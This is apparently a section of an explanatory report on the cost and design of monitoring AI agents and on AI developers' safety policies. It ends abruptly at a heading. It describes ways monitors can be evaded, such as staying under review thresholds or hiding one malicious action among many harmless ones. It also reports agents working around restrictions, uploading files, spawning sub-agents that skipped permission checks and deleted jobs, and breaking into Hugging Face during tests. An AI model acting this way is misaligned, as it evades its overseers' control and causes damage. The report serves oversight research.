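Companies probably skip worthwhile checks most often because they run out of money. A company that can't afford them all should rank kinds of session by the loss averted per euro spent, then read from the top of the list until it reaches its budget. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) distinguishes this problem, getting the best detection from a fixed budget, from its reverse, meeting a fixed standard of detection at the lowest cost. The second approach is more appropriate for severe harms, because a budget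 set in advance need not reflect the size of the risk.

Ranking is weaker when someone is trying to evade the monitor. A fraudster who learns that nobody reads payments under €1,000 will send invoices for €950. A company should therefore review a small random sample of all traffic, including what it considers safest.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor reads every session, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 8 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,250 points to a harmful session.

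In general, if a share π of sessions is harmful and f is the false-alarm rate,

share of alerts that are real = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f).

This is Bayes' rule, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls the result the base-rate trap. When π is tiny, f largely determines what share of alerts are real. For half of the alerts in the example to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 1.25 million sessions.

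A monitor can be worth running even if few of its alerts are real. At ten minutes each, 10,000 alerts take about 1,670 hours to review, roughly one person's working year. If an hour costs €50 and one alert in 1,250 is real, each real find costs about €10,400. That is far too much to spend on catching a €3 overpayment, but a low price for catching the theft of a customer database. The larger worry is that reviewers may not stay alert enough to recognise the one real case among 1,250.

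Published test results can hide this problem because researchers fill benchmarks with harmful examples. Pramod and colleagues avoid the popular F1 score, which changes with the proportion of harmful cases, and instead report recall with the false alarm rate held below 10%. This compares monitors better, but a 10% rate over 10 million sessions would still produce a million false alarms. That is too many for people to review, so a monitor at that setting can only screen sessions for another monitor.

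The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the developer counts actions or sessions. Claude Code's automated check has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, so a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Anthropic makes this tolerable by telling the agent why the action was blocked and letting it try another way. The system stops and calls for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

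Companies can set a stricter alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but this lowers recall. At a threshold that halted at most one harmless episode in 20, the monitor in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to set the threshold. A company can assign a value to catches and a cost to false alarms and monitoring, then maximise value minus cost. Or it can decide how many false alarms it will accept and maximise recall within that limit. The second method is easier when nobody can put a figure on the harm from a missed attack, and it suits a team that can review only a limited number of cases a day.

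### Two-stage monitoring

In two-stage monitoring, a cheap monitor reads all sessions and escalates the suspicious ones to a stronger monitor, which makes the decision. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages per session and e is the share escalated,

cost per session = c₁ + e × c₂.

A harmful session must get past both stages to raise an alarm, so

combined recall = d₁ × d₂,

where d₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful sessions that reach it. False-alarm rates multiply in the same way.

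In the example of 10 million sessions, suppose the first stage catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The second stage reviews only the flagged sessions, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. Together they catch about 86% of harmful sessions, and false alarms fall to about 500, so about one alert in 60 is real. If the second stage costs 50 times as much per session as the first, using both costs about 7% of what it would cost to run the second stage on every session.

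In practice, the second stage's task is harder than this, because the harmless sessions it receives already look suspicious. In Claude Code's check, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it still flagged almost 5% of the harmless actions it received and cleared about one in nine of the dangerous ones.

The whole system's recall therefore can't exceed that of its first stage. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag artificial attacks without reporting how often the later filters pass those attacks on to a human reviewer.

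#### What monitoring has cost

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. The best-documented reduction in cost comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to get dangerous information from its models, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reported 23.7% more computation and a 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals on ordinary traffic.

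*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced the compute its classifiers use. The company first built a classifier that read each answer together with the question, which was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. It then put a model about a third of that classifier's size in front, which escalated roughly 10% of traffic. Together with newer, more efficient models, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so adding the first stage contributed less to the saving.

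By then the first stage used 77% of the computation, because it still read everything. The team replaced it with a probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harm in the numbers the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system used 3.5% as much computation as generating the answers. The system refused 0.05% of queries. Testers who attacked it also found serious weaknesses at about a quarter of the earlier rate.

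Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1%, "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Overhead is measured relative to the cost of running the model, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small, cheap model. These results also concern conversations about weapons, which may be easier to recognise than a wrong payment. A probe also needs access to the model's internal computations, which the developer has but the wholesaler usually doesn't.

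Businesses without that access can use fixed rules as the first stage. In *StepShield* (2026), free pattern-matching rules settled 74% of agents' steps, and a small language model judged the rest at $0.0003 a step. At that rate, checking 1,000 steps costs about 8 cents, compared with 30 cents if the model judged them all. The saving barely changed when the share of rogue activity rose from 1% to 20%. But the saving is no benefit if the rules wrongly clear rogue steps, so a company should measure the rules' recall before relying on them.

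### How much people can review

The clerk who phones suppliers is the most expensive monitor in the wholesaler's system and may also be the least consistent. Most of the evidence comes from users of programming agents, who approve actions one at a time.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfectly attentive person would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless. Users' settings are more informative. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

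The company's experiment with swapped commands directly tested the testers' attention. The automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. Adding the testers' approval to the check would have raised its catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites 2012 research showing that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps. It adds that agents' actions are harder to review because the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere in the session, as it was in the Halden case.

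*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a script's name but not what it would do.

People can do considerably better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Those who had a model screen out routine actions first saw 10 requests instead of 18 and blocked 53.9%,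 a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size.

These people probably did so much better than the testers because they saw few requests, the descriptions were in plain language, and over a third of the actions were out of bounds. A supervisor has much less reason to pay attention to an agent that misbehaves once in 2,000 actions.

Yan also tested standing rules, which let users set in advance whether the agent could take each type of action, could not, or had to ask first. Users with these rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

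#### Fatigue

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. If each additional request makes people worse at judging the others, asking about more actions can reduce safety. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions and a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse. 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent the reviewer everything, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

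This result follows from the simulation's assumptions about the reviewer, as Turan acknowledges, and real reviewers make mistakes from the start. But it shows a weakness an attacker could exploit. In the same simulation, one malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval when the system escalated nearly everything. When the system was more selective, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

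#### Replacing requests with automated checks

One way to reduce requests is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can work freely but can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, although the protection depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly.

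OpenAI added an automated reviewer to Codex, its programming agent, to approve or deny actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer; under manual approval, users would have had to handle them all. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

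The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. But it doesn't monitor what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead it. They also warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

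*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, was much less favourable. It gave the agent tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Claude Code's permission check missed 81% of dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. One cause was that the agent could do damage by editing project files, which the check doesn't read. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so 81% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. The results do show that a check that performs well on plainly dangerous commands can still perform badly when the instructions are vague.

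The automated check should therefore review everything, and people should review the few cases where the stakes are high or the instructions unclear. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If the wholesaler's clerk had to approve all 200 payments a day and caught no more than the testers' 13.6%, each approval would prevent an average of about 37 cents in losses. If the AI monitor reads everything, the clerk has about two flagged payments a day to investigate and has time to phone the supplier about both.

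## What AI companies' safety policies require as models become more capable

Expected loss is a poor guide to catastrophes that have never happened. For these risks, the largest AI developers instead decide in advance what level of ability would make a model dangerous and which safeguards they will need once a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that had published one by March 2026.

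These policies cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's threshold, for instance, is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. No developer's policy specifies how closely the wholesaler should watch an agent that might lose €18,400. The policies matter most for the developers' own agents and for customers who might use a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid.

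### The original design

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last to follow the original design. It set capability thresholds, which were levels of ability that required stronger safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic fully tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had tested, and retested after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. To keep the lighter safeguards, the company had to show that the model was well below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

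One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. For monitoring, Anthropic had to decide beforehand what evidence would show that the system was operating within accepted risk. It also had to review the system regularly, fix successful attacks promptly and keep any logs needed for this. The policy set no figure for coverage, recall or speed of response, so Anthropic largely decided how intensively to monitor, even at the "fixed" levels.

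The consequences of falling short were much firmer. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as more sensitive automated monitoring. Failing that, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

Another threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk from a model with harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level, with monitoring as part of the evidence. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold when it rewrote the policy.

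### Version 3 and the "strong argument"

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that a given kind of catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and can use whatever combination of safeguards works. It no longer lists the controls that future models will need.

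The new policy also separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the industry, which the old policy combined. The plans are what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what other companies do. The recommendations are what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. The plans and recommendations differ at each of the four thresholds.

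To protect against known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep the ASL-3 protections its strongest models already have. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also plans to keep looking for ways they could be bypassed. This plan is nearly the same as the recommendation, and Anthropic expects to meet both.

The threshold for new kinds of weapon is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic plans to extend protections "at least as strong" to more kinds of use, but it does not commit to a stronger monitor. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which the safeguards should hold up against well-resourced attackers.

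The third threshold concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is autonomous and cunning enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first to agents inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors. Its recommendation mentions internal monitoring, restrictions on agents and review of their code. Anthropic itself plans to describe its monitoring in a Risk Report every three to six months. The plan sets no minimum level of monitoring, but Anthropic must record the change if it later departs noticeably from what it has described.

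The last threshold is automated research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In July the company clarified that the second test measures the overall pace of progress, so it would not be met if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. Agents could therefore do most of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold.

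### The "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic ties its most ambitious monitoring plan to the automated research threshold. The company wants "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development. It would gather records of all critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from the principles it has published for its models, and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the models.

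This goal sets very high coverage but leaves most of the other settings open. Unless the company adds a way to hold actions, searching records is offline monitoring and would not by itself prevent irreversible damage. The public version of the goal sets no minimum recall and no deadline for acting on a flag. Anthropic also decides which activities are critical.

The target date is 1 January 2027, and Anthropic still listed the goal as open on 19 October 2026. Anthropic can meet the goal before the threshold is reached, which matters because the company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Even if Anthropic meets the target date, it might have only weeks to test how well the monitoring works before needing it.

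The goal is part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public aims that the company describes as "not hard commitments". Its record on them is mixed. In 2026 it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards ahead of schedule, but moved a deadline for security research from May to September. It also retired a goal on keeping its models faithful to their published principles. For that goal, the company had checked a sample of its training data and found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped checking routinely. Stopping a duplicate check is reasonable if the check would have caught a problem had there been one.

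### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still ties safeguards to capability thresholds. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk, and OpenAI must then have safeguards while still developing it.

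OpenAI's requirements for models at the High capability level differ widely by risk category. A model that reaches High in biology or chemistry needs safeguards against misuse before external release. One that reaches High in cybersecurity needs the same safeguards against misuse, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model that can hack well and work alone might get past its sandbox or monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. A model that reaches High in self-improvement, meaning it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, needs only tighter security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment and that the framework sets no required level of assurance for safeguards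 in general.

OpenAI can also satisfy the requirement without monitoring, by arguing that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm because it can't act autonomously, has good values, follows instructions, or lacks the necessary access. Monitoring is needed only if OpenAI argues that the model works under effective oversight. The framework's examples of oversight include logs that nobody can edit and a second AI that supervises the agent's actions. Staff would test this oversight by pretending to be a hostile agent and checking that the monitors had high recall. This is a good test, but OpenAI presents it as an illustration and does not define "high".

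The framework has no safeguards yet for Critical models, so OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified some. This rule nearly applied in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, but smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

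On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The company slowed down at considerable cost, so the framework probably had some effect. But because both declarations came at once, there was never a time when OpenAI had declared a model Critical but lacked safeguards it considered adequate.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter monitoring rule outside the Preparedness Framework. The company requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training by trial and error or during evaluations. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for any other purpose. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security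 boundary is false. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs to extend the Preparedness Framework to match.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets two kinds of capability threshold. Critical Capability Levels are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Tracked Capability Levels, which the company added in April 2026, cover lesser but still significant harm.

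The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is the most relevant to agents. A model reaches this level when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This is a sensible trigger for closer monitoring, because a model that can evade basic oversight may already be doing so.

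When a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind first assesses the remaining risk, including from its own high-risk internal uses, before deciding whether to add safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards, and the one example it gives is chain-of-thought monitoring. It may instead decide that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies and needs no additional safeguards.

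Two critical levels concern AI research. A model reaches the lower level if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher level if it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company must then produce a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in its stated use, before releasing the model externally or putting it to high-risk internal use. It does not need a safety case to continue developing the model. The company may again choose monitoring as one of its safeguards.

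Google DeepMind's framework requires such safeguards for weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation only when a model is deployed externally. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

### How the policies compare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, including Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. Meta's framework influenced which abilities OpenAI chose to track. The list includes no Chinese developers. METR compiled it while version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was still current.

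The table compares the three policies described above.

| Trigger | Monitoring required | Internal use covered? | Does the promise bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | Blocking classifiers, extended to more uses for new kinds of weapon | Mainly concerns customers | A plan that does not depend on competitors |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI with sensitive access | A published description, with no minimum | Yes | Anthropic must report, but can change the monitoring |
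| Anthropic: automated research | "Eyes on everything" | Yes | A public goal |
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Optional, as one safeguard against misuse | No | A condition of release, with an exception for competitors' conduct |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Optional, as one safeguard against misuse or misalignment | If large-scale | The same |
| OpenAI: High, self-improvement | None | Security controls only | The same |
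| OpenAI: Critical, any category | Not specified in the framework | Yes, including development | A halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, if the risk is otherwise unacceptable | If high-risk | A condition of deployment, which the company judges |
| Google DeepMind: critical level for misuse | Optional | No | The same |
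| Google DeepMind: critical level for AI research | Optional, with a safety case | If high-risk | The same |

These policies bind the companies only to a degree, because each company wrote its own and can revise it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group's recommendation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also approve.

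OpenAI (2026) has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations in California and the EU, and describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Triggers that leave out autonomy and access

Most of the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies depend on what a model can do. Few depend on how much it does without approval or which systems it can reach, although both affect how much monitoring an agent needs.

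Anthropic's safety policy used to give autonomy more weight. The first version had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without help. In October 2024 the company reduced it to a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it had decided that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3. By 2025 a model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Leading models have since passed that length on METR's tests, and version 3 of the policy has no equivalent checkpoint.

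OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. It moved the ability to carry out long tasks without direction to a list of research topics, because it did not think the risks were understood well enough to set a full threshold. One of its criteria for tracking an ability is that it can be measured. That is fair for a threshold, but it means that monitoring rules follow the abilities that are easiest to test. As a partial remedy, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model can work alone for long periods and is also High in any tracked category.

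Developers choose the tools and permissions of the agents they deploy internally, so for these agents they cannot use the excuse that customers' uses are unpredictable. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is the best of the exceptions because it combines reliance, access and autonomy. But it is vague, and two careful people could disagree about whether an agent has "moderate" autonomy or whether sabotage is "plausible".

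The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap. It happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity capability only before "large-scale internal deployment", which on a natural reading excludes evaluations. An agent with tools and a route to the internet can do the same damage in either setting. OpenAI's new rule closes much of this gap because it applies to evaluations and depends on an agent's tools as well as its capability.

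### Whether one company should promise to act alone

Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 rewrite is that the risk to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

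Anthropic has replaced the old promise with ones that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model capable of automating research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

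The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that this leaves out the most likely case, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead. thezvi also objects that Anthropic now both makes the strong argument and decides whether it is strong enough. The old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they required the company to do what it had promised, even if that proved expensive, or admit that it hadn't. thezvi finds nothing in version 3 that must happen before a release.

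Williams and Freund began with similar worries but ended up more favourable. They note that the old promise was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They also doubt that the company would ever have paused. They think it is better for Anthropic to state its limits honestly than to make a promise it would not keep, and that the Risk Reports provide information that other companies don't publish in a structured way. They still want more unconditional promises, and observe that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress.

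Anthropic's rewrite of its policy removed little of substance on monitoring. The old ASL-3 criteria had no figures, and Anthropic never properly defined the levels above ASL-3. "Eyes on everything" is more concrete than anything it replaced. The bigger change is that falling short now has weaker consequences. Under version 2.2, inadequate safeguards would have stopped a release, whereas missing the January target would mainly embarrass the company.

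OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed an expensive threshold, which is also some evidence against the claim that companies won't do this. However, the Hugging Face incident had already put the company under pressure to be cautious.

The argument about competitors is much stronger for pauses than for monitoring. A company that stops training for six months may lose its lead. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, which is expensive but does not stop the work. Monitoring also protects a company's own models and systems from sabotage, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic could therefore promise minimum monitoring coverage and a maximum response time for its internal agents without waiting for its competitors. It could also promise not to expand the agents' access until it met both standards.

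## What AI companies monitor in practice and what they have missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how closely they monitor the agents their own staff use. OpenAI's monitor checks nearly everything its coding agents do. Anthropic's monitors check between one in 5,000 and all of its internal requests, depending on the type of traffic. The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic monitored only lightly.

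### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it monitors 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor reviews everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and chain of thought, and OpenAI sends the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes. This monitoring is very extensive, but it happens after the agent has acted. Faster review could eventually allow checks before an action takes effect, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

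In its first five months, the system read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts. That is about 46 a week, few enough for people to read each one carefully. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the top level, which OpenAI keeps for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model works steadily towards hidden goals.

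The monitor found agents working around restrictions to finish a task and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, after an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with instructions of its own, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. A monitor that read only tool calls would probably have missed the instructions, because they were in the agent's written replies.

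OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees mostly notice obvious misbehaviour. A model might also overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself. OpenAI runs several monitors over each session, including older models, which should help if they don't all miss the same misbehaviour.

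The unmonitored 0.1% of traffic comes mainly from custom software and agents running on employees' own machines, and its share of the risk could be larger than its share of the traffic. The 99.9% figure covers only coding agents at work, so it excludes the agent activity during training and evaluations that OpenAI's later monitoring rule covers.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering events up to 15 July, describes two offline monitors. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the agent wrote. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads what the agent received. The rates below come from passages quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and from a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They apply to most of Anthropic's staff.

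| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Agent's output | 100% |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Agent's output | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a significant effect, from the most common coding software | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
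| All traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything the first monitor flags | Input and output | 100% |

The 100% in the first row overstates how thorough that monitor is. If it were watching the wholesaler's agent, it would see the agent change Halden Paper's account number but not the forged email that prompted the change. The second monitor would see both. Roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the second monitor at some point.

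A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises what remains, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. OpenAI's monitor produces moderate alerts at almost the same rate, even though it covers a much larger share of the company's traffic. At both companies, automated systems select the few dozen cases that people see each week.

This makes Anthropic's second-stage filter very important. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the correct flags. Raising the sampling rates would do little good if the filter discarded the extra correct flags. Hiring more people to read sessions would allow a less strict filter, and might well be a cheaper improvement.

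### Whether the rates follow risk or convenience

Within the common coding software, monitoring rates follow risk, and Anthropic reads tool calls that might have a significant effect far more often than other tool use. But the rates vary most with the software the agent runs in. Widely used software is the easiest to connect to a monitor, and it is a sensible place to start because so much work passes through it. That doesn't make other software safer, since people often build custom software to have an agent do something unusual, such as attack a computer network in a test.

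ai.rud.is states that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If so, some of the company's riskiest activity had one of its lowest sampling rates.

In another incident in the Risk Report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor offline monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New blocking controls would very likely have prevented the incident, but when the report came out, offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all activity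 on such clusters.

Anthropic acknowledges other weaknesses in its monitoring but leaves the details out of the public report, partly to keep them out of future training data. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The weaknesses Anthropic already knew about were more severe than any of the new ones, so, as thezvi points out, the result is not very comforting.

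thezvi also argues that every output should have some random chance of review, however harmless it looks. Anthropic's 0.02% sample of all traffic comes close to this, but the company applies it inconsistently. Making it consistent would cost very little, since it involves one request in 5,000.

### Eleven months without classifiers or logs

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors' employers did the vetting, and many of them screened inadequately.

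The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so none of those exchanges could reach a reviewer.

Anthropic could have noticed this from the absence of flags alone. A later version of its classifiers refused about 0.05% of queries in ordinary use, nearly all of them presumably harmless. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 refusals. A weekly count of flags from each platform would have been zero for the contractors, which is implausible for a working classifier. Regular test messages to each platform, written to trigger the classifier, would have revealed the fault even sooner.

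The company still had the transcripts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people hired to attack the safeguards, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate attacks. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real risk, partly because most conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help.

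That is reasonable evidence that nothing terrible happened, although it depends on how much one model's search missed. It is much less reassuring about how well Anthropic knew its own safeguards. The company's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised that report's risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

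In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another problem on the same platforms. Some contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip, but it had already been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it had included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

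### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

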